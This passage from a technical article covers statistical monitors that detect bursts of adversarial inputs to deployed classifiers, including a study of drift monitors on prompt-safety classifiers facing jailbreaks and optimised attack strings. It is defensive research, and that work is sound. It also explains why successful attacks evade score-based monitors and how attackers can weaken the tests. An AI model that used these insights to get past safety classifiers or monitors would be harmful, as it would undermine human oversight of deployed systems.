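Here s is the similarity between the embeddings of x and y, taken from the layer just before the classifier's output, and q is the similarity between their pixels. Both are Gaussian kernels, each with its own scale. The constant ε lies between 0 and 1 and keeps some weight on the pixels, so the test can still find differences that the embeddings don't show.

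Suppose two images have a pixel similarity of 0.8, and ε is 0.1. If their embedding similarity is 0.9, the kernel is ((1 − 0.1) × 0.9 + 0.1) × 0.8, or about 0.73. If their embedding similarity is 0.1, the kernel is about 0.15. An attack that barely changes the pixels but moves the embedding can therefore change the kernel nearly fivefold.

It makes sense to look for an attack in the embedding layer, because the classifier computes its label directly from the embedding, so an attack can't change the label without changing the embedding. Gao and colleagues compared five layers of one classifier and found the largest gap between valid and adversarial images in this layer.

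They then used 500 valid and 500 adversarial images from the attack in question to tune ε and the two scales, maximising the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximates the power of the test. They measured the power on held-out images. A defender facing a new attack doesn't have hundreds of adversarial images from it, and a window of 50 inputs leaves few for tuning. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a defence that instead tunes its MMD test in a training phase and then uses it on incoming images. The tuning will help less if the real attack differs from the ones in the training phase.

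Against every attack, the new test had the highest power of the valid tests compared, and its false alarm rate on valid images stayed close to 5%. It also worked when the embeddings came from a different network than the one under attack, because adversarial images that fool one classifier often disturb another. However, tuning makes the test slower. A full run took 12.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain Gaussian kernel.

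### How much power, and from how few inputs

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this test again at the window lengths a monitor would use. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step many times, here keeping every pixel value within 4 of the 255 brightness steps of the original. The threshold was 0.05, and every window contained only adversarial inputs. The table gives the power, averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

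| Test | Window 10 | Window 20 | Window 30 | Window 40 | Window 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 29% | 49% | 65% | 76% | 83% |
| MMDAgg | 34% | 48% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52% | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread of embeddings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

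Adversarial inputs lower the p-value, at least when the test is run on the embeddings. But with only ten inputs, the 2021 test misses seven out of every ten attacks.

MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and DUAL combine several kernels to avoid relying on a single scale. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that tuning several kernels for power tends to produce near copies of the same kernel. Their method therefore also accounts for overlap between the kernels, so that each one adds something new.

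The spread statistic is much simpler, and it beats all of them. It uses two of the three averages in the MMD formula, the average similarities within the window and within the reference set. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is one minus its average similarity, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. In the earlier example, where the averages were 0.55 and 0.40, the spreads are 0.45 and 0.60 and the statistic is 0.15² = 0.0225. The p-value comes from random shuffles, as before.

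The statistic works because PGD changes how widely the embeddings scatter. Zhou and colleagues compared batches of valid and adversarial images and found that the adversarial batches had a clearly larger spread, while their MMD values largely overlapped with those of valid batches. Because the statistic squares the difference in spread, it would also react to a burst of near-identical inputs, whose embeddings scatter too little. It can't detect adversarial embeddings that all sit in a new place but scatter as widely as before, because the difference in spread is then zero.

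An adversarial image usually lies close to the boundary between two categories, so a little random noise should change its embedding more than a valid image's. The test in the noise row of the table adds noise to each input several times and compares how the embeddings vary in the window with how they vary in the reference set. This takes a lot of computation, because the classifier has to process every noisy copy. USAD combines the noise and spread statistics and gives less weight to the information they share.

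When a window contained only valid images, all of these tests raised an alarm in 3% to 6% of cases, close to the intended 5%. Adding valid images to an adversarial window lowers the tests' power, and the 2021 test loses power quickly. An attacker who knows the test and optimises against it can also reduce its power sharply, so the defender needs many more adversarial inputs to detect the burst.

These results do not fully answer Carlini and Wagner. Their CIFAR-10 images changed by less than one brightness step per pixel value on average, whereas the limit was 4 steps in the table above and between 6 and 20 in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. PGD also makes the classifier's error as large as it can within the limit, which probably moves the embedding far from where it started, while an attack that looks for the smallest change can stop as soon as the label flips. With a window of 50,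 USAD detected essentially every attack once the limit was 4 steps or more, but it was less reliable below that, and attacks that make the smallest changes remain the hardest to detect with any test.

*LOTTERY* (2026), which studies tests between samples of unequal size, also applies every test to embeddings from a fixed classifier, using PGD-altered CIFAR-10 images as a benchmark. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from one small image dataset and attacks with a fixed limit per pixel. These tests also require access to the classifier's inner layers, which someone who rents a classifier and gets back only a score does not have.

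### When only the scores are available

Leong studied that situation with four prompt-screening classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, and Leong trained them further on labelled prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are about a hundred times as large. The monitor used only each classifier's harm score.

Each run was a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. There were five kinds:

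- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased,
- harmful prompts in Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore,
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts,
- real jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) from public collections,
- harmful prompts with an added string of characters that an automated attack had optimised to fool DeBERTa.

The KS monitor used a window of 100 or 200. Leong ran each combination with 20 random seeds, for 800 runs in total. Each run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the control stream triggered none.

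By this measure the monitor detected 694 of the 800 changes, or 86.8%. All 800 streams raised an alarm at some point, but the other 106 runs didn't count because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the control stream raised one too (7 runs had both problems). The 86.8% therefore reflects the threshold more than the monitor's sensitivity. False alarms were most common in the runs with optimised strings, where 13 of DeBERTa's 40 runs didn't count. Leong could not identify the reason.

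With a window of 100, the average detection delay was 39.7 inputs, so about 40 of the 100 inputs in the window were of the new kind at detection. The delay varied widely between classifiers, as these averages over both window lengths show.

| Kind of prompt | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
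| Inside long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimised strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Optimised strings are the slowest kind of adversarial input to detect with DeBERTa but the fastest with Llama Guard. A delay measured on one classifier is therefore a poor guide to the delay on another, and a defender has to measure it on the classifier they run.

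Some rows don't measure quite what their names describe. The software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifier never received the harmful passage, and the monitor was reacting to the harmless text around it. Between 14% and 20% of the paraphrases that Leong checked by hand were refusals, because the language model had declined to rewrite the prompt. In a small rerun, removing the refusals that Leong could identify changed DeBERTa's average delay only from 38.0 to 37.8 inputs, so the refusals seem to have had little effect.

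Only the last row contains adversarial inputs in the sense used here, and DeBERTa's monitor seems to do well on it. But this set was not limited to successful attacks. On the 22 prompts that did fool DeBERTa, the same monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, as noted earlier. The full set probably contained many failed attacks that DeBERTa still scored as harmful, and the monitor was probably detecting the shift in scores that these caused.

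The small test was slightly easier than it should have been, because four of the 22 prompts were longer than 1,000 characters and lost their added string before scoring. DeBERTa scored those four between 0.75 and 1.00, and the other 18 at about 0.01. Four in 22 is 18%, so these prompts could open a gap of at most about 0.18 between the two cumulative distributions. With 100 scores on each side, the KS test needs a gap of about 0.19 to reach a p-value of 0.05, and Leong's threshold was stricter than that. With all 22 strings intact, even this gap would have mostly disappeared.

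The small result is unsurprising because most valid prompts get a low harm score, and an attacker's harmful prompt must also get a low score to pass the filter. A successful attack therefore looks normal on the score that the monitor tracks. A classifier with many categories has more outputs in which an attack might show, but the attacker controls those as well.

Scores alone can still be useful to a defender, because an attacker who searches on the live system may make a burst of failed attempts before one succeeds. Detecting attacks that already work requires a second signal in addition to the scores.

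## Choosing the window length

A monitor can miss adversarial inputs that clearly change the classifier's scores if its window also contains too many valid inputs. A shorter window contains fewer valid inputs but gives the test less data. For the KS test, we can weigh these two effects with simple algebra.

### How a long window dilutes a burst

Suppose the window contains b adversarial inputs and w − b valid ones. Let d be the KS distance between the scores of adversarial inputs and those of valid inputs, so d = 0.8 if, for example, 90% of adversarial inputs but only 10% of valid ones fall below some confidence level. Only a share b/w of the window is adversarial, so the expected gap between the window and the reference set is

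b·d / w.

The critical value from the KS formula is c·√(1/w + 1/n), where n is the size of the reference set and c is 1.358 at α = 0.05. When n is much larger than w, this is close to c/√w. The smallest detectable burst is the b at which the expected gap equals the critical value:

b ≈ (c/d) · √w.

Making the window four times as long divides the gap that a burst produces by four but only halves the critical value, so the burst must be twice as large to trigger an alarm. The table gives the results for d = 0.8, a reference set of 10,000 and α = 0.05. Its last column gives the smallest contamination fraction the test can detect when adversarial inputs arrive at a steady rate.

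| Window | Critical gap | Smallest burst | Smallest steady fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.430 | about 6 | 54% |
| 30 | 0.248 | about 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.136 | about 17 | 17% |
| 300 | 0.080 | about 30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | about 56 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | about 240 | 2.4% |

A burst of 30 adversarial inputs produces a gap of 0.24 in a window of 100, well above the critical value of 0.136. In a window of 1,000, the same burst produces a gap of 0.024, about half the critical value for that length, so the monitor will probably miss it.

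A burst whose expected gap just equals the critical value has only about an even chance of detection in any one test, because the observed gap varies around its expected value. If 10% of valid inputs and 90% of adversarial ones score below the point where the gap is widest, a 90% chance of detection requires about 22 adversarial inputs in a window of 100 and about 72 in a window of 1,000. A sliding window gives several chances to detect a burst, because a burst of 17 stays inside a window of 100 for 84 consecutive tests while the valid inputs around it change. But a monitor that tests after every input needs a much stricter threshold than 0.05. At 0.001, the smallest bursts whose expected gap reaches the critical value rise to about 8, 25 and 81 for windows of 10, 100 and 1,000, but they still grow as √w.

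If a fraction f of the window is adversarial, MMD² is f² times its value for a wholly adversarial window, so at 20% contamination an MMD² of 0.11 shrinks to 0.0044. The critical value for MMD² falls as 1/w instead of 1/√w, so the smallest detectable burst again grows as √w.

### The best length for a known burst

A window can also be too short. Until the window is as long as the burst, each added input is adversarial, so the gap stays at d while the critical value falls. Beyond that length, each added input is valid and dilutes the signal. The best window is therefore exactly as long as the burst. For a burst of 30 inputs, the gap is 3.2 times the critical value at a window of 30, 1.9 times at 10, 1.8 times at 100 and 0.5 times at 1,000. The test can still detect this burst if the window length is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but it can't do so reliably if the length is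 wrong by a factor of thirty.

Even when every input in the window is adversarial, w must be at least (c/d)², so the KS test cannot reliably detect a shorter burst. This limit is about 12 inputs when d is 0.4 and about 46 when d is 0.2. A defender who expects subtle attacks should therefore start with a signal that gives a larger d, since changing the window length does not lower the limit.

Adversarial inputs rarely arrive back to back. If valid users send nine inputs for every one from the attacker, a burst of 30 is spread over 300 inputs. The best window is then 300, and the expected gap of 0.08 only just reaches the critical value. A window of 100 would contain about ten adversarial inputs and have the same expected gap, but its critical value is 0.136. On a busy service, this mixing can affect detection more than the choice of w. A defender can reduce it by keeping a separate window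 for each account, but an attacker with many accounts can then spread the burst across them. Using both per-account windows and a window over all traffic covers both cases.

### Why a steady trickle needs a long window

An attacker who has found an input that works may not send a burst at all. Suppose a fixed fraction f of all traffic is adversarial. The expected gap is then f·d whatever the window length, because a longer window collects proportionally more adversarial inputs. The critical value keeps falling, so a longer window is better:

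w ≥ 1 / ((f·d/c)² − 1/n).

With d = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a test has about a 50% chance of detecting 5% contamination if the window holds about 1,300 inputs and the reference set holds 10,000. With an unlimited reference set, a window of about 1,150 is enough for the same chance. Raising the chance to 90% with the 10,000-input reference set requires a window of about 2,500.

At 1% contamination, the window must be about 29,000 inputs long even with an unlimited reference set. With 10,000 reference inputs, no window is long enough, because random variation in the reference set keeps the critical value above 1.358/√10,000, or 0.0136, while the attack produces a gap of only 0.008. With a million reference inputs, the required window is about 30,000.

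Such a long window would also miss a burst of fewer than about 290 adversarial inputs. It would flag a gap of 0.008 from any cause, and ordinary traffic can easily change by that much between a weekday and a weekend, so the defender would have to investigate many harmless changes to find one slow attack.

Leong simulated steady contamination with a KS window of 100 in streams of 5,000 inputs. The monitor needed 20% contamination to detect the attack in at least 80% of streams, with an average delay of 365 inputs. By the formula, a single window has even odds of detecting 17% contamination, which is close, considering that the simulation used a different score distribution and a stricter threshold. At 12% contamination the monitor still detected 55% of the attacks because it had thousands of chances, but the average delay rose to 1,421 inputs. For contamination this sparse, a method that accumulates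 evidence across the whole stream, such as CUSUM, is a better choice than a longer window.

### How published work sets the length

Researchers often give little or no reason for their window length. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that few studies examine which inputs a detector should compare, although this is one of the most important factors in detecting change. Bar-Shalom and colleagues call their window length "user defined" and test seven lengths between 10 and 1,000. They conclude that low error rates require a large window. But they altered every image in each changed window, so no valid images diluted the signal and a longer window could only help. Their conclusion therefore does not apply to short bursts.

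In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) compared 15 methods for detecting changes from a classifier's errors. They write that choosing the window size is difficult because large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. They set the window to 50 in all their experiments. The changes in their artificial streams were permanent and came about 10,000 inputs apart, so the experiments provide little evidence about detecting a change that ends after 30 inputs.

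The window length can sometimes be based on the physical system. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab et al., 2021) monitors the camera of a simulated car by combining conformal p-values from the last 20 images. The window is fixed at 20 because the car drives at a constant speed. The method also requires the images in a window to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is only plausible for a short stretch of video. A faster car passes each scene in fewer images, so the right length would change with its speed. For a classifier on a server, the right length would change with the rate of traffic. A window of 100 queries may cover two seconds of ordinary traffic at noon and ten minutes at night, while an attacker can send one query per second at any hour.

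The length of the test data can also limit the window length. Leong planned to test windows of 100, 200 and 500, but dropped 500 because only 300 changed inputs followed the start of each change. A window of 500 also could not have raised an alarm, because the monitor raises none until it has received 2w inputs, in this case 1,000, and each stream had only 800.

Of the two remaining lengths, the shorter was faster, with an average detection delay of 39.7 inputs for a window of 100 and 45.6 for a window of 200. In the 315 matched pairs of runs where both windows gave a valid detection, the shorter one detected the change 7.1 inputs sooner on average, although its false alarm rate was slightly higher. The √w rule predicts delays about 41% longer at 200, but they were only 15% longer. One likely reason is that Leong set each threshold from the largest gap in 50 attack-free streams of at most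 500 inputs. A window of 200 leaves few places in such a stream for a large gap to appear by chance, which lowers its threshold. The longer window also helps with weak changes, such as the one in Llama Guard's scores for Singlish prompts, which was the slowest to detect in Leong's tests.

The 22 prompts that fooled DeBERTa show dilution more clearly. Llama Guard scored 18 of them above 0.5 and few harmless prompts that high, so d was probably about 0.8. If each stream contained all 22 prompts once, the gap would be about 0.18 in a window of 100 and 0.09 in a window of 200. With a reference set no longer than the window, detection requires gaps of at least 0.19 and 0.136 respectively, so the test would narrowly miss the prompts with the shorter window and miss them by more with the longer one. Leong reports that with a window of 200, no classifier's monitor reliably detected these prompts.

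### What other fields have learned

Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct how a business works from its event logs, have studied window length for longer than those who work on adversarial inputs. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) warns that a small window may lead to false positives and a large one to false negatives. The false negatives come from dilution. The false positives increase because shorter windows mean more tests, even though a correct p-value gives the same false alarm rate per window at every length. At a threshold of 0.05, a stream of 10,000 inputs produces about 50 false alarms when split into 1,000 separate windows of 10, but an average of only 0.5 when split into ten windows of 1,000. Some tests also rely on formulas that are inaccurate for small samples.

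*A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021) tested how window length affects the detection of changes, using the F-score, which penalises both missed changes and false detections. When the tests included short logs of 2,500 process runs, the average score fell once the window exceeded 1,000 runs, because the window was then longer than the distance between consecutive changes. Without those logs, the score depended much less on window length. A burst also involves two changes close together, one when the attack starts and another when it stops.

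The same trade-off appears in theoretical results for permanent changes. *Online Change Points Detection for Linear Dynamical Systems with Finite Sample Guarantees* (2023) studies systems whose next state is a linear function of the current one, plus noise. With a window of N steps, the method detects a change within N − 1 steps with high probability. A larger N allows a lower false alarm probability but raises the bound on the delay. The guarantee does not cover bursts shorter than N − 1 steps.

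Regular cycles in ordinary traffic also affect the best window length. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings in two consecutive windows. With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it mainly found the leak, because every window contained the same mix of weekdays and weekends. A defender whose users behave differently at weekends could use week-long windows to detect slow changes. A week is far too long for detecting bursts, so it works better to use shorter windows and compare each with reference inputs from the same time of the week.

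The best length also depends on the test. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) reports that a window that works well for one test statistic may not work for another, and that the right length can depend on the number of dimensions and the amount of data. It recommends investigating the length for each application. The defender of a deployed classifier can easily do this by inserting bursts of known size into recorded traffic, running the monitor with several window lengths, and counting how many bursts each length detects at the same false alarm rate.

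### Running several lengths at once

The defender rarely knows how long the next burst will be, so it makes sense to run windows of several lengths in parallel. Alibi Detect, Seldon's library of drift detectors, accepts a list of window sizes for this purpose. Its documentation recommends small windows for responding quickly to severe changes and large ones for detecting slight changes. Hinder and colleagues proved that a comparison with one fixed window length always misses some changes, whatever statistic it uses, and that combining detectors reduces this problem.

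Testing several window lengths at once raises the false alarm rate. Three independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 would raise at least one false alarm 14% of the time. The Bonferroni correction fixes this by lowering each threshold to 0.05/3, which raises c from 1.358 to 1.547. The smallest detectable burst then grows by about 14%, from 17 to 19 inputs for a window of 100 and from 56 to 64 for a window of 1,000. This increase is small compared with the effect of a badly chosen single length, which can make the smallest detectable burst several times larger.

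It is worth running more than three windows. With windows of 10, 100 and 1,000, the worst case is a burst whose length falls midway between two of them on a logarithmic scale, such as 316. The nearest window is then too long or too short by a factor of about 3.2, which weakens the signal relative to the critical value by a factor of 1.8. Together with the correction for three tests, this makes the monitor about half as sensitive as one with a single window of the ideal length. Eight windows that double from 10 to 1,280 need a stricter correction, which raises the critical value c by 25%, but every burst in this range is within a factor of 1.4 of the nearest window, so the total loss of sensitivity is at most a third. Each further window raises c by less than the one before, because c grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests.

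The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because the windows overlap (the last 10 inputs are also part of the last 100), so their results tend to agree. Seldon's detector instead finds the thresholds by simulating attack-free streams with all the windows running together, and sets them to meet a single target for the average number of inputs before a false alarm. The documentation recommends running at least ten times that number of simulations. A defender who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 inputs would therefore need to simulate at least 100,000 streams, but only once for each reference set.

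All these windows should slide. The simplest alternative is to test separate blocks of w inputs, but Seldon points out that the monitor then can't respond to a severe change until the block ends. Separate blocks can also split a burst. If 30 adversarial inputs fall evenly across the boundary between two blocks of 100, each block contains 15, fewer than the 17 needed for even odds of detection.

### Windows that adjust their own length

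Another approach is to let the data determine the length. The best-known method is ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data change. ADWIN tracks the average of one number per input. This is usually whether the classifier made an error, but a monitor without labels can use a confidence or harm score between 0 and 1. For each new input, ADWIN does the following:

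1. Add the new value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. At each split, compare the averages of the two parts.
4. If any difference exceeds a threshold ε, report a change and drop the oldest values. Otherwise, let the window keep growing.

For a window of W values, split into parts of n₀ and n₁, the threshold is

ε = √( ln(4W/δ) / (2m) ), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

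and δ bounds the false alarm rate at each step. The value of m is close to the length of the shorter part, so a short burst at the end of a long window needs a large difference in averages.

Suppose that adversarial inputs score 0.5 higher than valid ones on average, and δ is 0.05. ADWIN then needs about 24 adversarial inputs to report a change with a window of 1,000, and about 28 with a window of 10,000. In the earlier example, the KS test with a fixed window needed 56 and 240. ADWIN largely avoids dilution because it also tests the newest inputs on their own, and the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the whole window.

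ADWIN is much worse at detecting trickles. If 5% of the traffic is adversarial, the average score rises by only 0.025, and ADWIN needs more than 12,000 inputs after the attack starts to detect it, compared with about 1,300 for the KS test. The formula for ε makes no assumption about how widely the scores vary, so ε is much larger than necessary when valid scores are close together. ADWIN also detects only changes in the average, so it misses attacks that change the spread of scores but not their average. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) list several successors in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. One of them, SEQDRIFT, replaces the formula for ε with a different statistical bound and keeps only a random sample of the older inputs.

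Other adaptive methods set the window length according to how varied the data is. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) describes a detector that lengthens its windows when a log contains many different kinds of process run and shortens them when most runs look alike. Compared with a window fixed at 25 runs, it raised the F-score from 0.45 to 0.85 and cut the average delay from 110 runs to 28. The fixed window was slower despite being short, because 25 runs were too few for the test to detect the changes promptly. But 25 was an unusually poor choice, so the comparison overstates the gain over a sensible fixed length. Adaptive methods can also leave some of the choice to the user. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* notes that one such method still needs a minimum and a maximum length from the user, and that poor values lead to false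 positives or false negatives.

Adaptive windows carry an extra risk under attack. ADWIN drops old data after it reports a change, so a burst can become part of its new baseline, as with a rolling reference. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attacker can inject false data to make a system adapt to a change that isn't real, or to slow its adaptation to a real one. A defender can still use ADWIN to raise alarms alongside a fixed reference set, but should not let those alarms trigger retraining automatically.

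For most deployments, several fixed windows of between about 10 and 1,000 inputs are the safer choice, because their behaviour is easy to predict from the √w rule and running them together requires only a small correction.

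## Setting the alarm threshold when the test never stops

Most of the calculations so far used a threshold of 0.05, a convention from experiments that researchers analyse once, but a monitor repeats its test continuously. With 100 separate windows a day, this threshold produces five false alarms a day on average, and at least one on 99.4% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring periods, warns that engineers who receive alerts this often begin to ignore them or switch them off.

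One false alarm per 100 days means one in 10,000 windows, so α has to be 0.0001. With a window of 100, a reference set of 10,000 and d = 0.8, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the KS critical value from 0.136 to about 0.224 and, by the burst formula, the smallest detectable burst from 17 to 28 inputs. In return, the defender gets 500 times fewer false alarms. Each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds three or four inputs to the smallest detectable burst. This tradeoff is worthwhile against an attacker who sends 50 inputs at a time, but a burst of 20 will now usually go undetected.

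A strict threshold also takes more computation or more data. At a threshold of 0.0001, a shuffling test needs at least 9,999 shuffles per window, and a conformal p-value needs at least 9,999 reference inputs.

Rules of thumb that ignore the window length are no safer. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that the population stability index, a popular measure of the difference between two histograms, often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 inputs. This is expected, because with ten histogram bins and a large reference set, the index averages about 9/w on attack-free traffic for a window of w inputs. For a window of 100, that is 0.09, just below the 0.1 that many teams use as the threshold for a change.

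### Stating the target

*gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Python package for detecting changes in data streams, offers two ways to state how many false alarms are acceptable. One is the probability of a false alarm within a fixed stretch of traffic, such as 5% per day. The other is the average run length, the average number of inputs before a false alarm when there is no attack.

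If false alarms occur at a constant rate, the waiting time is roughly exponential, and we can convert between a daily false-alarm probability and an average wait. A probability δ per day gives an average wait of 1/(−ln(1 − δ)) days, so 5% per day means a false alarm about every 19.5 days. Moen and colleagues checked the exponential approximation on 100,000 simulated streams and found that it fitted well for average run lengths of 100 and 1,000 inputs, but visibly less well for 10.

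A monitor can raise a false alarm well before its average run length. With an average run length of 1,000 inputs, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 is 63%. A monitor that averages one false alarm per 100 days has a 26% chance of raising one in its first month.

A probability target only holds for the length of traffic it names. Moen and colleagues calibrated one detector to a 5% false alarm probability over 100 inputs and then ran it for 10,000. The rate stayed close to 5%, but only because their test demands more evidence as the stream gets longer. A sliding window with a fixed threshold doesn't do this, so 5% per day grows to 99.4% over 100 days. For this kind of monitor the average run length is the more honest target. (Some methods bound the false alarm probability over an unlimited stream, but they accumulate evidence instead of testing each window afresh.)

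### Overlapping windows

The monitoring loop tests after every input, so neighbouring windows of 100 share 99 inputs. A service that receives 10,000 inputs a day runs 10,000 tests a day, compared with 100 if the windows didn't overlap. At α = 0.0001, an average of one window a day will trigger a false alarm.

These false alarms come in clumps because consecutive windows share nearly all their inputs. A standard approximation for the maximum of a moving average suggests that a window of 100 sliding one input at a time gives roughly 15 times as many separate false alarms as windows that don't overlap. So the monitor meant to raise a false alarm every 100 days raises one about every week. Getting back to 100 days requires an α of about 0.000006, which raises the critical gap to about 0.25 and the burst needed to trigger an alarm to about 32 inputs.

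The usual corrections for repeated testing, Bonferroni and the slightly less strict Šidák correction, don't account for this overlap. If the defender treated the million tests in 100 days as independent and set α to one in a million, false alarms would occur about once every 500 days instead of every 100, and the smallest detectable burst would be 34.

*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) measured the effect in simulations of a monitor that uses smartphone data to detect changes in a patient's behaviour. The monitor runs one test a day, and each test reuses most of the previous day's data. The target was a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in any 14 days. The results with one feature were as follows.

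| Threshold | False alarm within 14 days | Detected a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 every day | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 6% | 37% |
| Šidák | 6% | 37% |
| Calibrated by simulation | 11% | 45% |

Fourteen independent tests at 0.05 would have given at least one false alarm 51% of the time, so the overlap does reduce false alarms, but not nearly enough to make 0.05 usable. The two corrections were too strict and missed changes that the calibrated threshold caught. With ten features the gap in detection was wider, at 49% against 63% for the calibrated threshold.

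α is therefore only a rough guide to how often an overlapping monitor raises false alarms. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) reaches the same view of its own test, and treats α as a design parameter that "roughly" controls the long-run frequency.

### Calibrating on attack-free streams

The alternative is to measure the false alarms directly:

1. Choose a stream length, such as one day of traffic, and an acceptable probability δ of a false alarm in a stream of that length.
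2. Collect many attack-free streams of that length.
3. Run the complete monitor on each one, with the same window, reference set and step size that it will have in deployment.
4. Record the largest value that the test statistic reaches in each stream.
5. Sort these maxima and set the threshold at their (1 − δ) quantile. For δ = 5%, this is the 95th percentile.

A stream raises an alarm if and only if its maximum exceeds the threshold, so a fraction δ of the calibration streams would have raised one. This method doesn't require estimating the dependence between neighbouring windows, because the recorded maxima already reflect it.

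To target an average run length instead, Moen and colleagues simulate streams of that length and set the threshold so that 1/e of them (37%) stay below it. When several tests run at once, such as windows of different lengths, they first set a threshold for each test separately. They then divide each test's statistic by its threshold and record the largest ratio in each stream. Finally, they use those ratios to choose one factor and multiply all the thresholds by it, so that the combined monitor meets the target.

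Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise show in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) that thresholds derived from large-sample formulas can be badly miscalibrated. With one fixed threshold, the first full window also has a much higher chance of a false alarm than any later one, since each later window mostly repeats data that has already passed the test. This matters for a monitor that restarts after every alarm, because each restart brings a new first window. They therefore simulate a separate threshold for each time step. Simulation is slow for MMD, but they reuse most of the kernel sums, which cuts the work of setting up the detector by a factor of roughly 900 with 10,000 reference inputs and 1,000 simulated streams.

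Leong calibrated the KS monitor this way, setting the threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 attack-free streams, for an intended false alarm rate of about 3% per stream. On control streams of 500 harmless prompts, Leong measured false alarm rates of 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa.

Fifty streams are too few to estimate the 97th percentile reliably, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the second- and third-largest values. If the streams were independent, a threshold set there would have an actual false alarm rate between about 1% and 11% nine times out of ten. Leong did not test whether this noise explains the differences between the classifiers, but it is easily large enough to. With 1,000 independent streams, the range would shrink to between 2.1% and 3.9%.

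The streams were not independent either. Leong drew the calibration streams from a pool of 1,000 harmless prompts, enough for only two non-overlapping streams of 500. The controls came from the same pool, and one calibration stream contained the same 500 prompts as every control, so the monitor's false alarm rate on new prompts was probably higher than the figures above.

Stream length also matters. At 10,000 inputs a day, a false alarm rate of 2.0% per 500 inputs means a false alarm every two or three days, and 9.5% means about two a day. When Leong calibrated on streams of 800 inputs instead of 500, the threshold rose and detection fell, so a detection rate means little without the length of the streams used to set the threshold. In a test where harmful prompts built up to 20% of traffic, the monitor detected 87% of attacks with the threshold from the 500-input streams and 73% with the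 one from the 800-input streams.

A calibrated threshold's false alarm rate also depends on which reference set was drawn, and a deployed monitor has only one. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) checked false alarms on 2,000 attack-free streams and drew a new calibration set for each, so its results average over good and bad sets. Hennhöfer and colleagues distinguish this kind of average from the rate for a single set when they discuss conformal p-values. With 99 reference inputs, a threshold of 0.01 gives a false alarm rate of 1% per input on average across reference sets, but about one set in seven gives more than 2%. Their package can correct the p-values so that they are valid for the particular set with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but the correction reduces power.

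### How valid traffic breaks the calibration

Calibration only works if future valid traffic resembles the calibration streams. Mixed harmless traffic raised the per-stream false alarm rate of DeBERTa's monitor from 4.3% to 23.4% until Leong recalibrated the threshold.

The real increase could be larger. Before the test, Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which included 62% of the creative-writing prompts. In deployment, those high scores would reach the monitor too. Code made up only about 2% of the final 3,768 prompts, instead of the planned 15%. Leong also tested only DeBERTa.

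Recalibrating the threshold can make some attacks harder to detect when the reference set doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Suppose ordinary traffic always sits 0.08 away from the reference set in KS distance. A higher threshold stops the false alarms, but an attack that moves the scores the other way has to cancel that 0.08 before it produces any gap. It is better to replace the reference set with a sample of current traffic and then calibrate the threshold.

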